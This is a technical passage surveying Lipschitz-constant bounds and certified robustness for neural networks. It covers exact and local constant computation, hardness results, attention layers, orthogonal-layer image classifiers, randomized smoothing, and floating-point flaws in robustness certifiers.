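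A local constant L holds only inside its ball of radius r, so the certified radius is the smaller of r and |s|/L. A large ball has a large L, which reduces |s|/L, and a small ball has a small r, so one has to try several sizes. Xu and Sivaranjani did this for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, whose product bound was 236. The average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the product bound, but the product bound is a weak baseline, since LipSDP would also have improved on it.

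The results for smaller balls are more informative. For a network of 30 layers with 128 neurons each, the product bound was about 3 × 10^10, while the gradient at the centre of the ball had a length of only 0.0015. Below a radius of about 1/25, the most accurate version of the method gave bounds close to that length. The network used leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.01 for negative ones, so the network is affine on any ball too small for any neuron's input to change sign. The gradient at the centre is then the exact slope everywhere in the ball.

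Xu and Sivaranjani also compared methods on networks with random weights, 5 inputs and up to 70 layers, with a limit of 60 minutes per run. LipSDP finished only when they split the networks into blocks of 10 layers and multiplied the blocks' constants. For 60 layers of 120 neurons, the local bound was more than a billion times smaller than the split LipSDP bound. Much of this difference may reflect real variation in the slope rather than a better method, because the local bound covers only a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP's covers all inputs.

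### Exact constants

A piecewise-linear network is affine on each of its regions, and the Lipschitz constant of an affine map is the norm of its matrix. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest of these norms. There may be far too many regions to list, so exact methods search for the largest norm without visiting every region.

LipMIP (2020) describes the on/off states of a ReLU network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program. It measures input changes by the largest coordinate or the sum of the coordinates' sizes, but not by straight-line distance. LipBaB (2021), also limited to ReLU networks, uses branch and bound and handles straight-line distance too. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to every continuous piecewise-linear network, including those that take the maximum of several neurons or sort their values.

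The search can be followed by hand if we replace tanh with hard tanh, which has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. The score is then ht(2x) − ht(x) − 0.2. At first, each neuron's slope could be 0 or 1, so the score's slope lies between −1 and 2, and the upper bound is 2, as with LipSDP. Now split on the first neuron:

- If it has slope 1, then x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The second neuron must also have slope 1 there, so the score's slope is exactly 2 − 1 = 1.
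- If it has slope 0, the score's slope is 0 or −1, so its size is at most 1.

The constant is therefore exactly 1. Splitting into cases succeeds where LipSDP fails because each case includes the inputs on which it applies, and those inputs depend on the biases.

ExLipBaB always splits the part with the largest upper bound and discards parts whose upper bound is below the largest slope found so far. The running time is exponential in the worst case, but the search keeps valid lower and upper bounds throughout, so one can stop it at any time and use the upper bound in a certificate. Splittgerber suggests exact computation for small models that handle sensitive data and for testing how tight the bounds from faster methods are. An exact algorithm can still give inaccurate results because of rounding, as Zhou and colleagues show for some of LipMIP's results.

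### Sampled slopes are lower bounds

ExLipBaB begins by computing the gradients at a few random points, because the size of each gradient is a lower bound on L. The points must not lie on corners, where the computed gradient can be wrong. For example, the function x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is zero everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 returns a slope of 1 at x = 0. A certificate needs an upper bound on L, which samples cannot provide.

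CLEVER (2018) tries to bridge this gap with statistics. It samples many gradients near an input and fits a distribution for extreme values to the largest ones, from which it estimates the maximum. The following network defeats any such method:

f(x) = ReLU(1000x − 500) − ReLU(1000x − 501) − 0.5.

In an artificial example on [0, 1], the score is −0.5 up to x = 0.5, rises with a slope of 1,000 to +0.5 at x = 0.501, and stays there. A thousand random points have a 37% chance of all missing the rise. Every sampled slope is then 0, and no statistical fit to those zeros will recover the slope of 1,000. With an estimate of L = 0, the formula |s|/L would rule out a sign change at any distance from x = 0, although one occurs at x = 0.5005. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that CLEVER can significantly underestimate the constant even on small networks.

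### Hard even for convex networks

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the LipMIP paper later showed that the constant is also hard to approximate. In an input-convex network, the output is a convex function of the input, so every local minimum is a global one and a program can quickly find the lowest score on a box of inputs. If that lowest score is positive, the score is positive everywhere in the box, and proving this doesn't require the Lipschitz constant.

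Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that the global Lipschitz constant remains hard to compute even for about the simplest networks of this kind,

f(x) = ReLU(a₁ · x) + … + ReLU(aₙ · x),

with no biases and every output weight equal to 1. The gradient at x is the sum of those vectors aᵣ for which aᵣ · x is positive. The Lipschitz constant turns out to be the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of a₁, …, aₙ. To see why, let z be that longest sum. Moving from 0 in the direction of z by a distance of 1 raises f by at least ‖z‖, because the vectors in the sum contribute exactly ‖z‖ in total and ReLU can only add to this.

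With the vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−2, 1), the longest sum is (3, 0) + (1, 2) = (4, 2), so L = √20 ≈ 4.47, while the product bound is 6.48. The eight possible sums of three vectors are easy to check, but 300 vectors have 2^300 possible sums.

The number of inputs, d, makes a large difference. Only sums that occur as gradients matter, and with n neurons there are at most

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

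of them, where C(n, k) again counts the choices of k things out of n. For 1,000 neurons this is 2,000 with two inputs, about 83 billion with five and about 5 × 10^21 with ten. For any fixed d the count is a polynomial in n, but its degree rises with d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana asked whether this is avoidable, so that d affects the running time only through a separate factor g(d), which may be enormous, while the exponent of n stays the same for all d. They prove that it is not, unless FPT = W[1], an equality that most complexity theorists believe to be false.

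The proof translates the problem of finding a small pattern with k vertices inside a large graph into the problem of finding the longest sum of a network's vectors. Each vertex and edge of the pattern gets two input dimensions, in which the vectors form the sides of a polygon. The polygon's corners represent the places in the large graph where that vertex or edge could go. Further dimensions compare these choices, and the longest sum reaches a certain length only if all the choices fit together. The number of inputs, d, is 11k + 1 however large the graph is, so a method whose exponent didn't depend on d would also find small patterns in large graphs quickly.

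If d is fixed, listing the gradients takes polynomial time. If the accuracy is fixed instead, for example at 10%, there are algorithms whose running-time exponent doesn't depend on d. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana rule out an approximation scheme whose running time is g(d) times a polynomial in both the network's size and 1/ε, where ε is the relative error. These results concern the worst case over all networks of this form and don't determine how hard the problem is for a particular trained network.

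A lower bound on L is easier to prove than an upper bound, just as a sign change is easier to demonstrate than to exclude. A single list of vectors proves that L is at least some value, and anyone can check this by adding them up. A certificate requires proof that L is at most some value, and no short general proof of that is known.

### Attention has no global constant

An attention layer, the central part of a language model, receives a list of tokens, which are vectors that represent pieces of text or image. It replaces each token by a weighted average of all of them. In the simplest case, tokens are single numbers and every weight matrix is 1. The first output is then

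o = Σⱼ pⱼ · xⱼ, where pⱼ is proportional to e^(x₁ · xⱼ) and the pⱼ add up to 1.

Set the tokens to t, s and −s. This gives

o(t) = (t · e^(t²) + s · e^(ts) − s · e^(−ts)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ts) + e^(−ts)).

At t = 0 the numerator is 0 and the denominator is 3, so the slope is the derivative of the numerator divided by 3, which is

(1 + s² + s²)/3 = 2s²/3 + 1/3.

For s = 10 this is 67, and for s = 100 it is 6,667. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite L works for all inputs. Brau and colleagues single out attention as the exception among standard layers. The slope grows because moving the first token changes the attention weights at a rate proportional to s, and these weights multiply tokens that are themselves of size s. Softmax, the function that turns the products x₁ · xⱼ into weights, does not cause the growth. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026)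 proves that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, correcting an earlier value of 1.

On a bounded set of inputs, a constant exists again. Suppose every token lies between −R and R, and let V be the variance of the tokens under the weights pⱼ. Differentiating o gives

- p₁ + V + p₁ · x₁ · (x₁ − o) for the slope in the first token
- pₖ + pₖ · x₁ · (xₖ − o) for the slope in any other token xₖ.

The weights add up to 1. The variance is at most R², and so is the combined size of the last terms, because the tokens' average distance from their mean is at most R. The sizes of the slopes therefore add up to at most 1 + 2R². If no token moves by more than δ, the output moves by at most (1 + 2R²) · δ, however many tokens there are. For R = 10 the factor is 201, about three times the slope of 67 found above.

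A bound for one layer gives only a weak bound for a deep network, because the layers' factors multiply. Transformers, the networks built from attention layers, also add each layer's input back to its output. This raises the factor for a layer to 2 + 2R², where R is the maximum size of its input tokens, and can double R for the next layer. If the tokens start between −1 and 1, the factors for four attention layers are 4, 10, 34 and 130, and their product is 176,800.

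Layer normalisation, which most transformers also use, keeps the tokens from growing by subtracting the mean of a token's coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. With two coordinates a and b, the result is (1, −1) if a > b and (−1, 1) if a < b, so it jumps where a = b. To avoid dividing by zero, software adds a small number such as 0.00001 to the variance. This makes the function continuous, but its steepest slope is 1/√0.00001 ≈ 316.

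Both layers have replacements with better constants. Hyunjik Kim and co-authors, who proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, proposed L2 attention, which makes each weight proportional to e^(−(x₁ − xⱼ)²). Distant tokens then get almost no weight. For the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope becomes

(1 + 4s² · e^(−s²)) / (1 + 2e^(−s²)),

which never exceeds 1.65 and is almost exactly 1 at s = 10. With 1,000 distant tokens, half at s and half at −s, it can reach about 9, so long inputs still weaken the bound, though slowly. For normalisation, one can subtract the mean and leave out the division, which gives a constant of 1 but no longer limits the size of the tokens. Either change produces a different network, which needs its own training, so neither helps to certify a transformer that is already in use.

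For existing transformers, the practical alternative is to bound the scores over a small region of inputs without using a Lipschitz constant. α,β-CROWN did this for the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition.

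## Image classifiers with guaranteed radii

One can choose a Lipschitz constant first and build a network that satisfies it, rather than bound the slope of a finished network. One can also leave the network unchanged and average its outputs over random noise added to the image, because this average changes only slowly as the image changes. Both approaches give each image a certified radius within which its predicted class cannot change.

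### From two classes to many

Suppose that moving an image x by h moves the list of its class scores by at most L · ‖h‖, with straight-line distance on both sides. Let y be the winning class at x and j any other class, and let a and b be the changes in their scores. Then a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖h‖². The lead of y over j changes by a − b, and since

(a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²),

the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖h‖. If M is the winner's margin over the runner-up, the class therefore cannot change at any distance below

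M / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls exactly as fast as the runner-up rises. If distance is measured by the largest coordinate instead, the factor is 2. A bound based on the last layer can improve on √2. If that layer computes each score as wⱼ · z plus a constant, the lead of y over j changes at most ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ times as fast as z, and this factor is small when the two weight vectors are similar. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this kind for the network BRONet.

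Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, with colour values presumably scaled to run from 0 to 1. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of nearly 150 per unit. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary network's decision boundary is therefore closer to the image, even though its margin is 30 times larger.

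### Layers that preserve distance

Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, avoid the looseness of the product bound because they stretch no direction more than any other:

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

A network of orthogonal layers and activations with slope at most 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But an ordinary gradient step almost always makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so training needs some way to preserve or restore orthogonality.

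The simplest way to make a weight matrix W nearly orthogonal is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and co-authors introduced in 2017, use a multiple of the squared size of WᵀW − I. This works very well when the penalty is minimized alone. Brau and colleagues show that with suitable settings, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value s of W (the factors by which W stretches its principal directions) with s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. During training, however, the classification loss also changes the weights, so W ends up only nearly orthogonal, and the certificate has to use an upper bound on the actual norm of W.

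A parameterisation avoids this by computing W from other numbers in a way that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Take any square matrix θ and let A = θ − θᵀ. This A is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential is

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Transposing the series gives exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A), so exp(A) is orthogonal. For example, if θ has 0.5 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Its exponential has the rows (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878), which is a rotation by half a radian. Gradient descent can change θ freely while the layer's Lipschitz constant stays exactly 1.

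A program has to stop the series somewhere. Stopping after A²/2 in the example gives the rows (0.875, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.875), which lengthen every vector by 0.8%. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that layers built from a truncated series can exceed a constant of 1 for this reason. BRONet instead uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is any matrix with independent columns. This is a reflection, and it needs no series. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). A single layer of this type cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, but Lai and colleagues found that networks of such layers did at least as well overall as networks built with the alternatives.

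Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, so BRONet uses a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency. It then makes each of those matrices orthogonal. This requires complex-number arithmetic in every layer built this way.

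*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training. Each step replaces W with W · exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Because A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. Because A is small, the first few terms of the power series for exp(A) are nearly exact. When the size of A is below 0.05, stopping after the A²/2 term stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training images.

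No comparable method is known for convolution kernels. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels (the separate grids of numbers that a layer computes) one pixel horizontally or vertically. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift.

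A short argument for a row of pixels shows why. Suppose the first nonzero weight is p and the last is q, k places apart. Take two images, each black except for one white pixel, with the white pixels k places apart. As vectors they are perpendicular, and a linear map that preserves distances would keep them perpendicular. But their outputs overlap only where p meets q, so the dot product of the outputs is p · q, which is not zero. (The image has to be about twice as wide as the kernel. On a row of four pixels whose ends are joined, the weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserve distances, a case that the published proof overlooks.)

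Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 85.0% of unmodified test images with this setting, 79.0% when it shifted all channels and 62.2% when it shifted none.

### What bounded networks can represent

Limiting every layer's norm makes some simple functions hard to represent. The identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses the weights (1, −1) in one layer and (1, 1) in the next. Both have norm √2, so the bound given by the product of the norms is 2. Scaling both to norm 1 gives |x|/2, so the certified radii are half as large as they could be.

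GroupSort, an activation that sorts neurons within small groups, removes this loss. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of a vector. For example, a network can compute |x| by feeding x/√2 and −x/√2 into a group of two. The sorted pair is |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which the output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine into exactly |x|, and every layer has norm 1. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof is for distance measured by the largest coordinate and does not immediately carry over to straight-line distance.

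ReLU works too if the layer also passes its input through unchanged, since x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. According to Brau and colleagues, a 2025 theorem by Davide Murari and co-authors shows that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with such connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded set. Both theorems cover networks with a single output. The question appears to be open for networks with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

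### Training for a large margin

Scaling up the last layer of an ordinary network increases its margins, but it also increases L by the same factor, so the certified radii don't change. With L fixed at 1, certifying an image at radius ε requires a margin of at least √2 · ε. The required margin is 0.20 for ε = 36/255, a common test radius, and 1.41 for ε = 1. If the network classifies an image correctly by a margin of only 0.01, the certificate is valid, but its radius is too small to be useful.

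The training loss therefore has to reward a large margin. A common method subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so that the correct class has to outscore the others by more than the offset. Brau and colleagues also describe GloRo, which adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε. The image has a certified radius of ε exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score.

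Large margins on all images at once may be impossible. If two images a distance d apart get different classes, their certified radii cannot add up to more than d, or some point between them would have two classes. Lai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a statistical measure of how flexible a network is. Their loss multiplies the usual −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class, by (1 − p)⁵. This factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images that already have a comfortable margin have almost no effect on training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with the usual loss to 0.284 with theirs.

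### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the tables below, clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. The other percentages are certified robust accuracy at the stated radius. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
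| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the small training set. Adding data helps more than adding parameters. Generated images added 12 points to BRONet's result at 108/255 without making the network larger. The returns diminish, though, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about five points each time the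 training data doubles.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. LiResNet, in the first row, is an earlier network of the same general type.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
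| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The two LipNeXt rows describe different networks, each trained for its own radius. Training for a radius of 1 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads by only half a point over a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's main advantage is that it scales to larger sizes. A version with a billion parameters needed 8.9 minutes per pass through the training images on eight GPUs, while BRONet needed 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as layer width quadrupled.

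Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are robust, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Lai and colleagues measured both for a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, using the same distance measure and radii and a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack. At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 69.9% and accuracy under attack was 76.1%. At 108/255, they were 40.4% and 62.6%. At the larger radius, 22% of the images withstood the attack but had no proof of robustness, and nobody knows how many of them a stronger attack would break.

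Figures for different distance measures are not directly comparable, and proofs for one kind of change are weak when converted to another. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by c moves the image by √3,072 · c ≈ 55 · c in straight-line distance. A radius of 108/255 therefore covers changes of up to 1.95/255 in every value. BRONet certifies 42.5% of images at that radius, while a network trained specifically for changes of up to 2/255 per value certifies 62.7%, according to Lai and colleagues.

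### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing requires no bound on the network at all. It takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and records the predicted class. Repeating this gives each class a probability, and the smoothed classifier returns the most probable class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that its answer stays the same within a straight-line distance of

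(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The formula holds even though a classifier's answer jumps at its decision boundary. Suppose a classifier with one input x returns class A exactly when x > 0. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x, the probability of A is Φ(x/σ), which is a smooth function of x. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ.

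No other classifier can do worse than this one. Suppose the noisy images that get class A have probability p when the noise is centred on x, and move the centre by h. Moving the centre multiplies the probability density at a point z by

exp((h · (z − x) − ‖h‖²/2) / σ²),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of h. The set that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points where this factor is smallest, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to h. That is the one-input example again, and for it Φ⁻¹(p) falls by exactly ‖h‖/σ. For every classifier, then, the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz.

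Cohen's radius is derived in the same way as the radius for bounded networks. A's lead over B can shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each transformed score separately, so one can fall at the maximum rate while the other rises just as fast. The transformation makes the radius larger. Without it, p has a slope of at most 0.4/σ, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would give a radius of only 0.50.

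### How many noisy copies a proof needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from random samples and uses a lower bound that is correct with a chosen confidence. With p_A set to this bound and p_B replaced by 1 − p_A, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If all n noisy copies get the same class, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius that n samples can guarantee.

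| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many samples makes the radius about 2.5 times as large. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Hu and colleagues note that most published tests therefore use 1,000 images or fewer.

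They also consider an error rate of 0.1% too high for security-critical uses. But when the vote is clear, a higher confidence level reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the chance of a wrong bound from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the radius from 1.91 to 1.82.

Several papers from 2026 try to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster, and up to 494 times faster on small devices. It calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network, so the guarantee depends on how well the approximation matches the real network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the computationally intensive certificate with a faster substitute and limits how often the substitute wrongly certifies an image. That limit is an average over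 many images, so it guarantees less about any particular one.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28, far more than the certified radius of 0.64 in the example. Ordinary classifiers fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and co-authors trained theirs on noisy images, and later work put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds in that case because the denoiser and classifier together are also a classifier.

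Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, as the denoiser. In 2022 they reported certified accuracy on ImageNet of 71% at a radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1, without training the diffusion model or the classifier for this purpose.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that this design gives the classifier images unlike those it trained on, because the diffusion model subtracts an estimate of the noise and any error in that estimate stays in the image. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and the denoised image grew with σ. They therefore search for the noise that most degrades the classifier's predictions and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods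 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests a denoiser whose output is random even for a fixed input, using 250 ImageNet images. Taking a vote among five denoised versions of each noisy image, instead of using one, lowered clean accuracy but raised certified accuracy. This may be because voting raises the probability of the right class when it is already high and lowers it when it is low, and large radii require a probability close to 1. If each version gets the right class with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a majority of five is right with probability 0.991, and the radius for σ = 0.5 rises from 0.64 to 1.19. If each version is right with probability 0.4, a majority is right with probability 0.32.

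### Why noise fails against changes to every pixel

The number of pixels matters if an attacker may change every colour value by up to c, even though Cohen's formula does not contain it. In an image with d colour values, such a change has a straight-line length of up to c · √d. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so c = 8/255 gives a length of 12.2. Even with p_A = 0.99, certifying a radius of that length requires σ ≈ 5.2, about five times the full range from black to white. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, σ ≈ 0.75 would be enough. The conversion becomes weaker as images grow, but *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art certificates for this kind of attack.

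Other kinds of noise do not help. In 2020, Avrim Blum and co-authors proved that any noise that gives this guarantee for all classifiers must have a mean square of at least a constant times d · c² in 99% of the pixels. The same year, Aounon Kumar and co-authors proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the largest c that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

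Let v be a change of +c or −c in each of the d colour values, so that ‖v‖ = c · √d, and suppose that 99% of the noise, measured along the direction of v, falls in a band narrower than ‖v‖. A classifier could return class A inside that band around x and class B outside it. Class A would then have a probability of 99% at x, but almost all noisy copies of x + v would fall outside the band, and B would be the most likely class there. To prevent this, the noise must spread over a distance of about c · √d along v, for every pattern of plus and minus signs. Averaged over all these patterns, the mean square of the noise along v equals its mean square per colour value, so the typical noise in a single value must also grow like c · √d.

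These theorems apply to certificates that use only the class probabilities and must hold for every possible classifier. A method that also used facts about the particular network, such as a bound on its slope, could in principle do better.

### Choosing between them, and what a radius covers

At radius 1 on ImageNet, smoothing reached 54% certified accuracy in 2022 and LipNeXt reached 22.4% in 2026. Smoothing had the advantage of a classifier trained on far more images, but the extra data is unlikely to explain the whole gap of over 30 points. Smoothing also works with any classifier, including transformers. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

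LipNeXt and BRONet need one evaluation per image, and in exact arithmetic their certificates cannot be wrong. A smoothed classifier needs many evaluations even to predict a class, and its guarantee is about exact probabilities, which the program only estimates. Bounded networks like these therefore suit a system that has to certify every image as it arrives, while smoothing is better when larger radii justify minutes of computation per image.

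Neither approach covers large changes. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 36/255 allows a change of one brightness level (out of 255) in 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 allows the same change in about 43% of the values, but it is too small for a single black pixel to turn white, which is a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 1% of the full range is a distance of 0.55, which exceeds the largest radius in the table. Shifting a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel is a distance of nearly 10. The certificates rule out a change of predicted class from any invisible change within the radius, including those an attacker would calculate, but most differences between two photographs of the same object are far larger than the radius.

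## Proofs about real numbers, programs in floating point

A certified radius applies to a function of real numbers, but the program that classifies the image computes in floating point. This format stores a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. Float32, the most common version, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits, while float64 keeps 53 binary digits and float16 keeps 11. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but they undermine the guarantees provided by both the intermediate value theorem and the Lipschitz certificate.

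### Rounding turns a curve into steps

A computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, roughly the precision of float16, has no numbers between 1.66 and 1.67. If it computes the score 3x − 5, it gets 4.98 − 5 = −0.02 at x = 1.66 and 5.01 − 5 = 0.01 at x = 1.67. Neither calculation involves rounding, yet the score goes from negative to positive without being zero, because the computer cannot represent the exact root, 5/3. Bisection still works in a weaker sense, since it ends at two neighbouring inputs where the score has opposite signs.

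Lipschitz bounds suffer more. Take the network

ReLU(x + 100) − 100.

For x ≥ −100 this is just x, so L = 1. The three-digit computer gets different results:

- At x = 0.51, the sum 100.51 rounds to 101, and the score is 1.
- At x = 0.49, the sum 100.49 rounds to 100, and the score is 0.
- At x = −0.4, the sum is 99.6, and the score is −0.4.

The program computes a step function, which is flat over short stretches and jumps between them. Between 0.49 and 0.51, the score rises fifty times as fast as the Lipschitz constant L allows. At x = 0.51, the certificate |s|/L guarantees no sign change within a distance of 1, but the input −0.4 is 0.91 away and has a negative score.

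The order of operations also affects the result. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results in floating point. Two machines that run the same network but add the products in different orders can therefore compute slightly different functions.

### Estimating a norm from below or from above

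Rounding and programming errors can also affect the certifier, the program that computes L and the radius. GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial class for uncertified images, comes with a certifier that multiplies the layers' norms to get L. It estimates the norm of each layer's matrix M by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it by MᵀMv, and uses ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. The norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low. An L that is too low makes the radius too large. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1% too low, the radius is about 11% too large.

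Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and co-authors published in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It rests on two facts:

- The norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M.
- The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the norm.

The method replaces M by MᵀM n times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the square root n times. Every stage gives a valid upper bound. For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true norm is 2. This method and power iteration, started from the vector (1, 1), give the following values.

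| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.9971 | 2.0010 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1 and the radius is twice as large as it should be.

### Three flaws in GloRo's certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found problems in GloRo's code besides its choice of power iteration.

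The most serious one was in the step that rescales v to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first added 0.000000001 to the length. In a layer with very small weights, this constant can be larger than the length, so v shrinks at every step and the estimate comes out too low. For a layer with the single weight 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094.

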